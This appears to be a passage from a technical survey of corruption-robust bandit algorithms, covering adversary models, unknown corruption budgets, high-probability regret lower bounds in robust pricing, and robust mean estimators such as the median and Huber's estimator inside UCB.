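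COBE avoids this limit because running a copy in fewer rounds reduces the corruption it meets but not the complexity of the problem. Marinov and Zimmert's result on changing rewards illustrates the difference. Suppose that the mean rewards change S times, at times chosen by an adversary that knows the learner's past choices. If the learner's regret with one change is of order s·√(KT), then for any S above order s² there is a problem on which its regret is at least of order (S/s)·√(KT), or T if that is smaller. This holds even if the learner is told when each change happens. An algorithm that knows S has regret of about √(SKT). A copy that runs in 1% of the rounds meets 1% of a committed adversary's corruption, but it still faces nearly every change. If the changes do not depend on the learner's choices, existing algorithms come close to √(SKT) without knowing S, although some have an extra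 T^(3/4) term in their regret.

Errors in a linear model behave more like diluted corruption. If the true mean rewards differ from a linear function by up to ε in every round, a copy that runs in a fraction p of the rounds meets a fraction p of the total error, and nobody can concentrate the error on a particular copy. Pacchiano and colleagues run CORRAL over a doubling grid of guesses for ε and get regret of order d√T + ε√d·T for changing sets of arms, the same order as if they knew ε.

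Pacchiano and colleagues also show that, to match the best copy's regret, the learner has to know how fast that regret grows. For some problems, the best copy has regret of order T^x for an unknown x, and any master's regret grows as a higher power of T.

### Sharing one set of data between the guesses

One algorithm avoids leaving the copies short of data by having them share it. *Corruption-Robust Sparse Linear Contextual Bandits with Knapsack Constraints* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies a learner that also has limited resources, such as an advertising budget, and a committed adversary that can falsify both the rewards and the recorded resource use.

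Shared-Grid runs one copy of the learner for each guess of the budget, with guesses of 0, 1, 2, 4 and so on. The copies share the same observations and fitted model, and differ only in the width of the uncertainty margin they add. In each round, every copy recommends an action, and a master algorithm draws one of them. The master is EXP4.P, a relative of EXP3.P that combines recommendations. If the copies learned separately, a copy that the master seldom followed would need data on actions that the master never chose.

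If the learner learns from all its actions, its regret is of order √T + C, up to logarithmic factors, under two further conditions. The data collected for each action must be varied enough to fit the model, and the learner must play each action at least a constant fraction as often as any guess recommends it. EXP4.P's minimum probability shrinks as T grows, so it does not ensure the second condition. Setting aside some rounds for random exploration removes the need for both conditions but raises the regret to order T^(2/3) + C·T^(1/3).

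The master adds a term of 20(1 + Z)·√(T(K + 1)·log(3M/δ)) to the regret bound, where M is the number of guesses plus one and Z is a factor that converts resource use into reward. In the paper's simulations, with three actions, Z = 2 and 80,000 rounds, this term is at least 69,000 for any δ. That exceeds the best possible total reward, about 49,800, so the theorem guarantees nothing at that scale.

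The simulations are more encouraging. Compared with each method's own regret on clean data, corruption at C = 4,000 raised Shared-Grid's regret by 1.3% of the best possible reward and a non-robust version's by 2.6%, averaged over 20 runs. Wang, Li and colleagues say that Shared-Grid's master still adds visible regret when there is no corruption, and they do not claim that Shared-Grid's total regret is lower.

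## Does the price come from linear rewards or from an adversary that sees the action?

The extra regret from not knowing the corruption budget C comes from the adversary seeing the action. A learner that doesn't know C can match the best guarantees for a known budget up to logarithmic factors, with or without linear rewards, if the adversary commits to its corruption before seeing the action. It can't do so when the adversary sees the action first, even with two ordinary arms.

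The results for separate arms and for linear bandits differ in the adversary as well as the reward structure, so comparing them can wrongly suggest that not knowing C matters only when rewards are linear. BARBAR and Tsallis-INF, whose regret grows only linearly in an unknown C, are algorithms for K separate arms and face a committed adversary. The theorem that rules out such a guarantee concerns an action-observing adversary. It comes from work on linear bandits by Bogunovic and colleagues, and He and colleagues sharpened it in the same setting.

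Some papers encourage the same comparison. He et al. begin with Gupta et al.'s rate for separate arms and ask whether linear algorithms can match it. They explain only in a later remark that the two papers count the budget differently. Wei et al. list Robust Phased Elimination's √T + C² bound next to their own √T + C bound, although the C² bound holds against a stronger adversary.

### Changing one thing at a time

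The table separates the effect of linear rewards from the effect of an adversary that sees the action, leaving out constants and logarithms. In the unknown-budget column, the entries for the action-observing adversary assume a learner that keeps the best regret rate when there is no corruption.

| Rewards | Adversary | C known | C unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| K separate arms | Committed | √(KT) + C | √(KT) + C |
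| K separate arms | Action-observing | √(KT) + KC | √(KT) up to C = √(T/K), no guarantee beyond |
| Linear, fixed arms | Committed | d√T + √d·C | d√T + √d·C |
| Linear, changing arms | Committed | d√T + dC | d√T + dC |
| Linear, fixed or changing arms | Action-observing | d√T + dC | d√T up to C = √T, no guarantee beyond |

With K = d = 20, a million rounds and C = 10,000, the bound against a committed adversary is about 14,000 for separate arms and 65,000 for linear rewards with fixed arms, whether or not the learner knows C. If the adversary sees the action, the bounds rise to about 204,000 and 220,000 when the learner knows C, and neither holds when the learner doesn't.

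The impossibility theorem doesn't depend on linearity. The proof by Bogunovic and colleagues uses two arms with orthogonal feature vectors, which makes the problem an ordinary two-armed bandit written in linear notation. Wang and colleagues adapt He and colleagues' version of the theorem to K-armed bandits.

When the adversary is committed, an algorithm for linear bandits can achieve regret that grows linearly in C without knowing C. Li, Lou and Shan (2019) gave such an algorithm in *Stochastic Linear Optimization with Adversarial Corruption*. A year later, Bogunovic and colleagues proved that this was impossible against their adversary, which sees the action. Li, Lou and Shan's algorithm explores d perpendicular directions at random, in epochs like BARBAR's, so a committed adversary can't concentrate its budget on the exploration rounds. Its regret bound is of order d^2.5·C·log T/Δ plus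 a term of order d⁶/Δ², up to logarithms. The result is only about rates, since even with d = 2 the first epoch lasts tens of millions of rounds.

COBE and G-COBE, later master algorithms by Wei et al., improve the rate for linear bandits to √T + C when C is unknown, ignoring factors of d. Those factors can be large. For changing arms, COBE with VOFUL has a bound of d^4.5·√T + d⁴C, whose first term alone is about 700 million with 20 features and a million rounds. He et al. point out that COBE with CW-OFUL gives d√T + dC, the same rate as CW-OFUL when C is known.

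### Turning changing arms into fixed ones

A platform often has a different list of eligible ads for each visitor. Hanna, Yang and Fragouli (2022), in *Contexts can be Cheap*, assume that each round's set of arms is an independent draw from one distribution, and show that the problem is then equivalent to a linear bandit with fixed arms. In each round:

1. The learner chooses a parameter vector φ from past data, before it looks at the current set of arms.
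2. It plays the arm in the current set that has the highest reward according to φ.

Let g(φ) be the average, over the random sets, of the feature vector of the arm that φ selects. Because rewards are linear, the expected reward of selecting arms with φ is ⟨θ, g(φ)⟩, where θ is the true parameter. Each φ therefore behaves like a fixed arm with feature vector g(φ), so an algorithm for fixed arms can choose among the φ's.

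Suppose one ad has features (1, 0) for every visitor, and a second has features (0, 1) for half of the visitors and (0, 0.5) for the rest. With θ = (0.4, 0.5), always showing the first ad corresponds to the fixed arm (1, 0) and earns 0.4 per visitor on average. Always showing the second corresponds to (0, 0.75) and earns 0.375. Choosing φ = θ shows the second ad to the visitors for whom its features are (0, 1) and the first ad to the others, which corresponds to (0.5, 0.5) and earns 0.45.

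If the learner doesn't know the distribution of the sets, it estimates g from the sets it saw in earlier phases. The estimation error makes the rewards deviate from linear by about one over the square root of the phase length, which a fixed-arm algorithm can tolerate with slightly wider margins.

The reduction also preserves the corruption budget. If a committed adversary changes the reward of every available arm by at most c, it changes the expected reward of each g(φ) by at most c. The total budget is therefore the same in both problems, and a fixed-arm algorithm that doesn't need to know C still doesn't need to after the reduction. Hanna and colleagues obtain d√T + d^1.5·C this way, but they didn't know whether the factor d^1.5 was necessary. Liu and colleagues later found a fixed-arm algorithm with a factor of √d, so the reduction should bring the corruption term down to √d·C for random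 sets as well. If an adversary chooses the sets, the best known corruption term is dC and the lower bound is √d·C, so the optimal dependence on d is still open.

*Mixing Makes Markovian Contexts Cheap for Linear Bandits* extends the reduction to sets that depend on earlier ones, such as the options of a robot whose location changes gradually. Past rewards then carry information about the current set, so g(φ) no longer gives the right average. The paper therefore passes each reward to the fixed-arm algorithm only after a delay of about log T/(1 − β) rounds, where β between 0 and 1 measures how slowly the dependence on the past fades. By then, the current set is almost independent of the data the algorithm used to choose φ. For β = 0.9 and a million rounds, the delay is about 140 rounds. The delay adds regret of order √(T × delay), which is about 12,000 ignoring other logarithmic factors, compared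 with 20,000 for d√T with 20 features. The framework also covers corruption.

### What the dimension changes

Linear rewards make a committed adversary more harmful. Its corruption adds regret of order C when the arms are separate, but can add √d times as much when rewards are linear. Liu and colleagues' algorithm for fixed arms shows where the √d factor comes from.

Their algorithm works in epochs of doubling length. Throughout an epoch of m rounds, the learner draws arms at random from one fixed distribution, chosen to measure all directions well. Let G be the average of aaᵀ under this distribution. To estimate the reward of an arm b, the learner multiplies each observed reward by

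M = bᵀG⁻¹a,

where a is the arm it played, and averages the results over the epoch. If the adversary changes a played arm's reward by ε, the estimate for b shifts by Mε/m.

Under this distribution, the multiplier M has absolute value at most d and the average of M² is at most d, so the average of |M| is at most √d. An action-observing adversary can wait for draws with a large multiplier and shift the estimate by up to dC/m. A committed adversary must choose its changes before the draw, so the expected shift is at most √d·C/m. The learner widens its elimination margin by twice the corresponding bound and drops every arm whose estimate trails the best by more than the margin. Corruption then adds about √d·C to the regret per epoch with a committed adversary, or dC with an action-observing one, over about log T epochs.

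With 20 separate arms, the learner plays each one 5% of the time. The multiplier is 20 when the learner plays b and 0 otherwise, so it averages 1 and a committed adversary gains no factor of K.

Suppose instead that the arms are all the vectors of 20 entries equal to +1 or −1, up to scaling. The average size of the multiplier is then about 3.5. The adversary can raise the reward by ε for every arm that agrees with b in more than half of its entries, and lower it by ε for every arm that disagrees in more than half. No reward changes by more than ε, but the estimate for b rises by about 3.5ε, because the regression fits the pattern by shifting its estimate of θ. Liu and colleagues cite a lower bound by Lattimore and colleagues to show that, in general, no algorithm can avoid the factor √d.

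The learner must randomize to get this benefit. Liu and colleagues prove that every deterministic algorithm, including CW-OFUL, still has a corruption term of order dC in the worst case, because a committed adversary can predict its next arm. The same is true of Robust Phased Elimination if it plays its arms in a predictable order.

Not knowing C adds little to the √d·C rate. Liu and colleagues note that COBE turns their algorithm into one that works without C as an input, with an extra factor of log T.

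### Corruption that is itself linear

The factor √d disappears if the adversary can only shift θ, so that arm a's reward changes by ⟨c, a⟩ for some vector c. The regression represents this corruption correctly, so the average shift in the estimate for b is exactly ⟨c, b⟩, the change the adversary made to b, and corruption can't spread from other arms. Hanna and colleagues credit Lee and colleagues (2021) with regret of order d√T + C for this case, and Wei and colleagues list the same algorithm as having a corruption term of C when the budget is unknown. With separate arms, any set of changes is linear because each arm has its own coordinate, which is another way to see why the corruption term for separate arms has no factor of K.

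*Best-of-Both-Worlds FTRL for Linear Bandits* (Zhao and Tan, 2026) studies linear corruption, with regret measured on the corrupted losses. Under this measure, the corruption term in Tsallis-INF's regret for separate arms grows only like √C. Zhao and Tan's algorithm achieves the same √C growth for linear bandits with finitely many arms and a single best one, without knowing C.

The geometry of the arms still affects the coefficient. In a linear bandit, one informative arm may reveal which of the others is best, so the clean regret can be of order log T even when the smallest gap Δ is tiny. With corruption, a small Δ can still increase regret. Zhao and Tan construct instances of this kind on which every learner has regret of at least order √(C/Δ), or √T if that is smaller. With Δ = 0.01 and C = 1,000, √(C/Δ) is about 316, ten times √C.

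### A curved set of arms

With infinitely many arms, even the √C rate can fail. In Zhao and Tan's example, the arms form a curve. The arm at position s, for s between −1/4 and 1/4, has features (1/2 + s, s⁴), and θ = (0, 1), so its loss is s⁴. The best arm is at s = 0, and the curve is almost flat around it, so the arm at s = 0.03 has a loss of less than a millionth per round.

The adversary tilts the curve by changing the first coordinate of θ from 0 to +ε or −ε in every round. The best arm for the tilted losses is then (ε/4)^(1/3) to the left or right of the centre, depending on the sign. If ε is 1/(8√T), the learner can't reliably tell the sign within T rounds, so it can't do well for both signs. Over a million rounds, this tilt uses a budget of about 94 and moves the best arm by about 0.03. If the loss instead rose in proportion to the distance from the best arm, a tilt this small would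 not move the best arm.

The resulting regret is at least of order C^(2/3) when C is of order √T, so no learner can guarantee log T + √C on this set for all budgets and horizons. Replacing s⁴ with a higher even power flattens the curve further and brings the exponent closer to 1.

This result matters more for theory than for a realistic run. For a million rounds, the theorem guarantees a regret of only about 0.74, and at this budget the lower bound doesn't exceed √C until after 10¹⁹ rounds. The bound also applies to a learner that knows C, so it measures the harm of corruption on a curved set, not the extra regret from not knowing the budget. Regret on the true rewards can be of order C in any case, so the example doesn't contradict the √T + C guarantees.

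### Which adversary fits which situation

The right model depends on whether the adversary can see the learner's choice before falsifying the data. A bot that loads a page, checks which ad is on it and then places a fake click is an adversary that sees the action.

Someone who poisons a log before the learner starts using it has to act without knowing which entries the learner will look at. The committed model covers this case and is somewhat pessimistic, because it lets the adversary react to the learner's past choices, which this person can't do. Fake reviews, the example that Li and colleagues use, also fit the committed model if the reviewers post them whether or not the platform recommends the restaurant.

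Editing a log afterwards is different, because the intruder can see which choices the learner made. It matters whether the change comes before or after the choice, and the application alone doesn't determine this. Lykouris et al. and He et al. both cite click fraud but model it with different adversaries.

The committed model also requires that the adversary can't predict the learner's random draws. If a platform decides overnight which ad each of the next day's visitors will see, and the schedule leaks, an adversary can choose its targets as precisely as if it saw every page.

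A learner that doesn't know whether the adversary sees its actions could assume that it does, since such a guarantee also holds against a committed adversary with the same budget. However, the learner may then give up a better guarantee against a committed adversary. With two ads and a million visitors, SE-WR with a fixed guess of 707 has no guarantee at C = 10,000, whereas Tsallis-INF loses at most about 23,000 clicks on average if the adversary is committed.

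## Does a high-probability guarantee cost more than one on average?

A high-probability guarantee requires more regret than one on average if the learner doesn't know the corruption budget C. With fixed gaps, Tsallis-INF has an average regret of order log T + C. A bound that is linear in C and holds with probability at least 1 − 1/T needs log²T in place of log T. The adversary in this section is committed unless stated otherwise.

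### What an average leaves open

In the two-ad example with C = 1,000, Tsallis-INF loses at most about 4,000 clicks on average. That bound alone doesn't rule out losing 100,000 clicks in 4% of runs. Always showing the worse ad would lose the same number.

A simplified learner shows how such failures happen. Suppose the rewards have no noise and the learner tests the worse-looking arm with probability c/t in round t. The adversary makes the better arm look worse for the first 1,000 rounds and then stops, so the next test corrects the mistake. With c = 2, the chance that no test has happened by round 10,000 is about (1,000/10,000)², or 1%. The average delay is only about 1,000 rounds, which is proportional to the corruption, so the expected regret is of order C. But about one run in a hundred takes at least 9,000 rounds to recover.

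To recover by round 10,000 in all but one run in a million, the learner needs c = 6, because (1/10)⁶ is one in a million. For the failure probability to be 1/T, c has to grow in proportion to log T. The learner makes about c·log T tests on clean data, so the number of tests is then of order log²T. Over a million rounds, raising c from 2 to 6 increases the number of tests from about 28 to 78. Over 10¹² rounds, c has to be 12, and raising it from 2 to 12 increases the number from about 56 to 314.

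### Why two logarithms multiply

High confidence alone doesn't require the second logarithm. Auer and Chiang (2016) note in *An algorithm with nearly optimal pseudo-regret for both stochastic and adversarial bandits* that, on clean data, a learner given T can limit the plays of an inferior arm to order log(T/δ)/Δ² with probability 1 − δ. Setting δ = 1/T only doubles the logarithm. SE-WR, which is given C, also has a single logarithm in its high-probability bound.

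A learner that doesn't know C has to keep checking, since a longer run of good evidence could also mean a larger budget. BARBAR does this in epochs, and Gupta and colleagues prove that with probability 1 − δ its regret is of order

KC + Σ (log T/Δ)·log((K/δ)·log T).

In BARBAR's high-probability bound, only the second logarithm depends on δ. For two arms and a million rounds, it is about 8 at δ = 1% and about 17 at δ = 1/T. At a fixed δ, it grows like log log T. BARBAR's bound on expected regret has a log²T factor because it is derived from the high-probability bound by setting δ = 1/T. Tsallis-INF can avoid this factor because its analysis bounds expected regret directly.

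The bound for the layered race of Lykouris and colleagues contains the same product, because each of its roughly log T layers adds a term of order log(KT/δ)/Δ for every inferior arm. *Cooperative Stochastic Multi-agent Multi-armed Bandits Robust to Adversarial Corruptions* (2021) removes the factor K from the corruption term but keeps both logarithms. For a single learner, its high-probability bound is of order C + K·log T·log((K·log T)/δ)/Δ, where Δ is the smallest gap.

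### Repeated pricing

The proof that the second logarithm is necessary uses a version of the posted-price problem in which all T buyers value the item at the same unknown amount v between 0 and 1. As before, the seller sees only whether each buyer accepts the price. Regret is Tv minus the revenue. A price slightly below v loses almost no revenue, while a price slightly above v loses the whole sale. Kleinberg and Leighton showed in 2003 that the best possible regret without corruption is of order log log T.

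The adversary can falsify the sale signal in up to C rounds. *Toward Optimal Regret in Robust Pricing* (Kalupahana, Castiglioni and colleagues, 2026) handles this with a binary search that rechecks both ends of the price interval and goes back a step when the signals contradict earlier ones. Once the interval's length is at most 1/T, the seller has to decide whether to trust it.

If the seller knows C, it checks both ends until the interval has passed C + 1 times. At least one of those checks was uncorrupted, so the interval is correct, and the seller posts the interval's lower end from then on. Regret is of order C + log T. This algorithm is deterministic, so its guarantee holds whether or not the adversary sees the price first.

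If the seller doesn't know C, no fixed number of checks is enough. The seller can detect that an interval is too low by posting its upper end, but not by posting its lower end, because the buyer buys at the lower end in either case. Posting the upper end loses a sale when the interval is correct, so Kalupahana and colleagues' seller does so with probability 4·ln(T/δ)/n, where n is the number of visits to that interval. This is the c/t schedule from the simplified learner, with c proportional to log T. If the upper end sells, the seller goes back a step and reduces n, so it checks this interval more often in future. With probability 1 − δ, the regret is of order C + log T·log(T/δ). With a million rounds, δ = 1/T and clean data, the seller posts the upper end about 1,000 times.

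This guarantee requires the adversary to decide whether to attack a round before the seller draws the price. An adversary that sees the price first could attack only the rare upper-end checks, as in the tradeoff between clean regret and robustness.

*Decoupling Corruption and Horizon in Robust Contextual Pricing* (Castiglioni and Stradi, 2026) extends both results to valuations that depend linearly on d features. The regret is of order dC + d²·log T when the seller knows C, and not knowing C adds d·log T·log(T/δ). Castiglioni and Stradi quote an earlier bound for an unknown budget that contains C/δ. That bound is useless at δ = 1/T because it exceeds T for any C above 1.

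### The pricing lower bound

Castiglioni and Stradi also prove that no algorithm without knowledge of C, randomized or not, can guarantee regret O(C) + o(log²T) with probability at least 1 − 1/T for every C. The o(log²T) term is any term that grows more slowly than log²T. The theorem holds even when there are no features and the adversary picks the attacked rounds before the first sale.

Suppose an algorithm guarantees regret of at most aC + b·log²T, where a is any constant and b is a small constant that depends on a. The proof compares a clean instance with valuation 1/2 to a corrupted one with valuation 1. We call a price high if it is above 1/2.

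1. In the clean instance, each high price loses a sale worth 1/2. If the regret is at most b·log²T, the seller posts at most 2b·log²T high prices.
2. Divide the horizon into intervals that run from round s + 1 to round gs, where g is a constant of about 4a + 5 and each interval starts where the previous one ends. There are order log T of them. If b is small enough, at least half contain no more than log T/(2·log 2g) high prices each. Some particular interval therefore has this few in about half of all runs or more. The adversary can identify it in advance, because it depends on the algorithm and not on the coin flips.
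3. In the corrupted instance, the budget is C = 2s. The adversary attacks the first s rounds and another s rounds drawn at random from the chosen interval. In an attacked round, it reports a sale only if the price is at most 1/2, as if the valuation were 1/2.
4. Give the seller the same coin flips in both instances. Prices of 1/2 or less sell in both, so the signals are identical up to round gs unless a high price falls in an unattacked round of the interval. Each high price falls in an attacked round with a chance of at least 1/(2g), even given that the others do. The chance that all of them do is therefore at least 1/(2g) raised to the power log T/(2·log 2g), which is 1/√T.
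5. When this happens, the seller posts prices of 1/2 or less in nearly all of the (g − 1)s rounds of the interval and loses at least 1/2 in each. That is more than the guarantee allows. The overall probability is at least about 1/(2√T), far above the permitted 1/T.

With a = 1, g is 9. The guarantee allows regret of at most 3s, but the seller loses at least 3.75s. Over a million rounds, the failure probability of 1/(2√T) would be one in 2,000 instead of one in a million.

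The argument works for high-probability guarantees because the attacks in the second stage are random. The adversary needs only a small chance of covering every high price, even if it fails to hide the truth in a typical run. That chance is large compared with 1/T unless the seller posts order log T high prices in every interval. The runs in which the adversary succeeds add little to the average loss, because each loses at most gs in the interval, which is a constant multiple of C, and such runs are rare.

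The argument fails when the seller knows C, because the seller can then behave differently in the two instances despite identical signals. If the allowed failure probability is some other small δ instead of 1/T, the same counting gives a lower bound of order log T·log(1/δ), so the second logarithm comes from the confidence level, as in BARBAR's bound.

The constants are very small. For a = 1, b is about 0.005, so b·log²T is less than 1 over a million rounds, and the proof's conditions hold only from about 10³⁰ rounds. The theorem establishes how the regret must grow, but the simplified learner is a better guide to its size at realistic horizons.

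### The same argument with two arms

Castiglioni and Stradi state the theorem only for pricing, but the proof also covers the K-armed bandit. It uses the guarantee only at valuations 1/2 and 1, and it distinguishes only between high prices and the rest. A seller restricted to the prices 1/2 and 1 faces an ordinary two-armed bandit:

| Instance | Arm "price 1/2" pays | Arm "price 1" pays |
|---|---|---|
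| Clean, valuation 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Corrupted, valuation 1 | 1/2 | 1, reported as 0 in attacked rounds |

The adversary changes one arm's reward by 1 in each of 2s rounds that it picks in advance, so it is a committed adversary with a budget of 2s. Steps 1 to 5 rule out a bandit algorithm with regret O(C) + o(log²T) at probability 1 − 1/T.

The log²T dependence in high-probability bounds like BARBAR's is therefore unavoidable, at least for a constant gap. This derivation doesn't show how the lower bound depends on the number of arms or on the gap when it is small.

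### Auer and Chiang's earlier impossibility result

Auer and Chiang found the same threshold ten years earlier in a related problem. They asked whether one algorithm can have regret of order log T when rewards are random and of order √T when an adversary chooses them freely. The answer depends on how regret is defined. An adversary that sets all the rewards leaves no true rewards to compare with, so regret is the total reward of the best single arm minus the learner's total, on the rewards the adversary set. Auer and Chiang distinguish three versions:

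- The regret of a single run, which a high-probability guarantee bounds.
- The expected regret, which compares the learner in each run with the arm that was best in that run.
- The pseudo-regret, which compares the learner's average total with that of the arm with the highest average total. It is never larger than the expected regret.

They prove that a learner whose pseudo-regret on random rewards is at most of order (log T)^β, for some β below 2, cannot have strong guarantees in either of the first two senses. For any α < 1 and ε > 0 and a large enough T, some rewards fixed in advance give the learner regret of order T^α with probability of order T^(−ε). An adaptive adversary, which reacts to past choices, can make the learner's expected regret nearly proportional to T.

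Their proof also relies on a stretch with too few tests. The first arm always gives a reward of 1/2, and the second gives 1 with probability 3/8 and 0 otherwise. The horizon is divided into order log T phases, each three times as long as the one before. A learner with so little regret plays the second arm only about (log T)^(β−1) times in some phase. From that phase on, the adversary raises the second arm's probability of giving 1 to 5/8. The rewards from so few plays can still look like draws from the old distribution, and the learner misses the change for the whole phase with probability larger than T^(−ε).

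The impossibility does not hold for pseudo-regret. A learner that detects the change plays the first arm while it is better and the second arm afterwards, so it does better than either arm alone and its regret is negative. These gains can offset the large losses in other runs. Auer and Chiang use this to get an algorithm with pseudo-regret of order log T on random rewards and √(T·log T) against an adversary. Tsallis-INF's guarantees on corrupted rewards are also for pseudo-regret, so they don't conflict with the theorem. An adaptive adversary removes the gains by lowering the second arm's probability again once the learner starts to play that arm more often. The exponent 2 is the threshold, since an earlier algorithm by Bubeck and Slivkins has pseudo-regret of order log²T on random rewards and, with high probability, regret of order √T, up to logarithms, against an adversary.

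This theorem has no corruption budget, but its construction implies one. Suppose the second arm's true probability is 5/8 throughout and the adversary lowers it to 3/8 until the chosen phase. If each phase is g times as long as the previous one, and the chosen phase has length L, the corruption is about L/(4(g − 1)) on average. A learner that misses the change has regret L/8 in that phase alone, which is (g − 1)/2 times the corruption. For large enough g, this exceeds any fixed multiple of C. The lower bound for two arms therefore doesn't require noiseless rewards.

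This version also suggests how the bound depends on the gap. It takes about 1/Δ² plays to gain a given amount of evidence about an arm with gap Δ, so the learner should need order log²T/Δ² plays of each inferior arm, adding order log²T/Δ regret per arm. That would match BARBAR's clean term for every arm, but a full proof would have to track the gap through each step.

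## Can robust averages protect an index policy?

Robust averages protect an index policy when false rewards make up a limited share of every arm's data and the gaps between arms are large enough. They do not protect it from an adversary that uses a total budget to corrupt the first few rewards of one arm.

The contamination level ε now takes the place of the budget C. In most of the work below, each reward is false with probability ε, and a false reward can be any number. The learner knows ε or an upper bound on it.

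### Averages that resist outliers

Suppose a hundred ratings between 4 and 6 have an average of 5. If a typing error turns one of them into 5,000, the average jumps to about 55, while the median stays between 4 and 6. Statisticians have several such robust estimators:

- The median is the middle value of the sorted data.
- The trimmed mean drops the smallest and the largest values, a share α at each end, and averages the rest.
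- Huber's estimator is the number θ at which the pulls of all the observations cancel. An observation x pulls by x − θ, but never by more than a limit β in either direction. For very large β this is the ordinary mean, and as β shrinks to 0 it becomes the median.
- Catoni's estimator works the same way, except that the pull of a distant observation keeps growing like a logarithm, and the scale at which the slowdown starts grows like σ√n, where σ is the standard deviation and n the number of observations.

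These estimators help even without false data. If the learner knows only that the variance is finite, the ordinary mean is guaranteed only to be within σ/√(nδ) of the truth with probability 1 − δ. Catoni's estimator is within about σ√(2·log(1/δ)/n) with the same probability. For δ of one in a million, the bound is about 5.3σ/√n for Catoni's estimator and 1,000σ/√n for the ordinary mean.

With contamination, the error of a good robust estimator has the form

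constant × σ√(log(1/δ)/n) + bias.

More data shrinks the first term but not the second, which is a bias of order σε for normal rewards. If all the false rewards are very large, the median of the observations is the quantile of the genuine reward distribution at level 1/(2(1 − ε)). At ε = 5%, this is the 52.6% quantile, which is 0.066σ above the true median. No estimator of a normal mean has a smaller worst-case bias.

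If the learner knows only that the variance is finite, the bias is of order σ√ε. Compare an arm that always gives a reward of 0 with one that gives 10 with probability 1% and 0 otherwise. The second arm has σ ≈ 1 and a mean of 0.1. An adversary with ε = 1% can make the first arm look exactly like the second, so every estimator is off by at least 0.05 on one of them. The corresponding bias for normal rewards is 0.013.

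Catoni's scale suits heavy tails but not contamination. A share ε of outliers, each pulling by up to β, shifts Huber's estimator by roughly βε. If β grows like σ√n, the shift grows too, and Basu, Maillard and Mathieu found that the resulting bandit algorithm has linear regret (*Bandits Corrupted by Nature*, 2022). They keep β fixed at 4σ or more. For asymmetric rewards, a fixed β adds a bias of up to 2σ²/β, because clipping cuts more from the longer tail. Choosing β near σ/√ε balances this bias against the shift from outliers and gives a total bias of order σ√ε.

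The benefit of a robust average such as the median depends on the range of possible rewards. Altschuler, Brunel and Malek (2018), in *Best Arm Identification for Contaminated Bandits*, give the example of a salary survey in which answers range from zero to a million dollars. If 10% of the answers are false (ε = 10%), they can move the mean by about $100,000, but they can move the median by only about $2,800 if the true salaries are roughly normal with a standard deviation of $20,000. Robust averages don't help with clicks. Each reward is 0 or 1, so contamination shifts the click rate by at most ε, and the median would only show whether most users clicked.

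### What goes into the index

A robust version of UCB replaces the average in each arm's index with a robust estimate and adjusts the bonus. The noise part of the bonus needs a larger constant because robust estimators use the data less efficiently or have looser error bounds.

Adding the bias to the bonus as well matters only when arms have different variances. Otherwise it adds the same number to every index and leaves their order unchanged. In the worst case, the adversary raises the estimate of an inferior arm by the full bias and lowers that of the best arm by as much. Bozgan and Tekin (2022), in *Robust Pareto Set Identification with Contaminated Bandit Feedback*, prove that the learner then cannot resolve a gap smaller than twice the bias, even with unlimited data. It may play the wrong arm forever, although each such play adds no more than that gap to the regret.

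The learner also has to play each arm a minimum number of times before the estimate is reliable. With probability εⁿ, all n rewards from an arm are false, and then no estimator can help. UCB requires confidence of about 1 − 1/t² in round t, so at round one million with ε = 5%, each arm needs at least 10 observations. In general, the minimum is of order log t. The ordinary mean has no such minimum on clean data with light tails.

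### Medians and trimmed means

Kapoor, Patel and Kar (2019), in *Corruption-Tolerant Bandit Learning*, replace the mean in UCB with the median. Their guarantee holds when true rewards are normally distributed and false rewards are limited in size, though the learner need not know the limit.

Laura Niss and Ambuj Tewari removed that limit in *What You See May Not Be What You Get*. They had education in mind, where students or paid online workers rate explanations of maths problems. Estimates of careless answers in surveys run from 1% to 30%, most commonly 8% to 12%. Their algorithm, crUCB, uses the index

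trimmed mean + (σ₀/(1 − 2α))·√(4·log t/N),

where N is the number of plays of the arm, σ₀ an upper bound on the noise and α an upper bound on ε. A second version uses the shorth mean, the average over the shortest interval that contains a share 1 − α of the data. It can remove false rewards that lie close together on one side, which the trimmed mean would reach only by discarding much of the sample.

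If α is at most Δ/(4(Δ + 4σ₀√(6·log T))), where Δ is the smallest gap, the regret of the trimmed version is at most

8σ₀√(KT·log T) + 15 × (sum of the gaps).

This is the same order as for UCB on clean data. The condition on α is strict because the proof allows every false reward left after trimming to be as extreme as the largest genuine one, which is of order σ₀√(log T). Without the condition, the bound for any α below 1/4 has an additional term of order ασ₀T.

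Niss and Tewari tested crUCB with five arms over 1,000 rounds. The best arm's ratings averaged 9 out of 10 and the others' averaged 8. The adversary falsified 5% or 10% of the ratings at random, lowering the best arm's ratings and raising the rest. With σ₀ ≈ 1.3, the theorem covers contamination only up to about 0.7%, and the regret bound of roughly 1,900 exceeds the 1,000 lost by choosing a wrong arm every round. In the simulations, contamination still affected crUCB only slightly. The median rule of Kapoor and colleagues performed about as well. Tsallis-INF did worse than the UCB variants on clean data and deteriorated further as contamination rose. Each result is an average over only 10 runs.

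### HuberUCB and its lower bound

Basu and colleagues wanted an algorithm that handles errors that are not malicious. In their example, a beekeeper compares treatments by counting dead mites by hand. One published data set has an average count near 100 and a standard deviation above 200, while a simple counting model would give a standard deviation of 10. Their adversary, called Nature, draws false rewards independently of what the learner does.

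They first show what no algorithm can avoid. Take two arms with 0-or-1 rewards, or any two fixed values, each with standard deviation σ. Contamination makes the better one look worse and the other look better, so the observed gap is only about (1 − ε)Δ − 2εσ. This gives three ranges of difficulty:

- If Δ is at most 2εσ/√(1 − 2ε), the arms can look identical. At ε = 5%, ads with click rates of 0.526 and 0.474 can both show a rate of 0.5.
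- For larger gaps up to 2σ, logarithmic regret is possible, but the observed gap takes the place of Δ in the number of plays.
- For gaps above 2σ, the learner still needs at least log T/((1 − 2ε)·log((1 − ε)/ε)) plays of the inferior arm, however large the gap. At ε = 5% and a million rounds, this is about five.

HuberUCB uses Huber's estimator for each arm, with a separate β and bonus. An arm with too few plays gets an infinite bonus, which enforces the minimum exploration. For symmetric rewards and β = 4σ, the regret is of order log T if Δ(p − ε) > 32σε, where p is the probability that a genuine reward lies within 2σ of its mean. When gaps are small compared with σ, the number of plays of an inferior arm is of order σ² log T / (Δ(p − ε) − 32σε)². This has the same form as the lower bound, with 32 in place of 2.

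Recomputing Huber's estimator from all the data in every round is slow. A second version, SeqHuberUCB, recomputes it only when the number of observations reaches a power of two and makes small corrections in between, but its regret bound is about three to four times as large.

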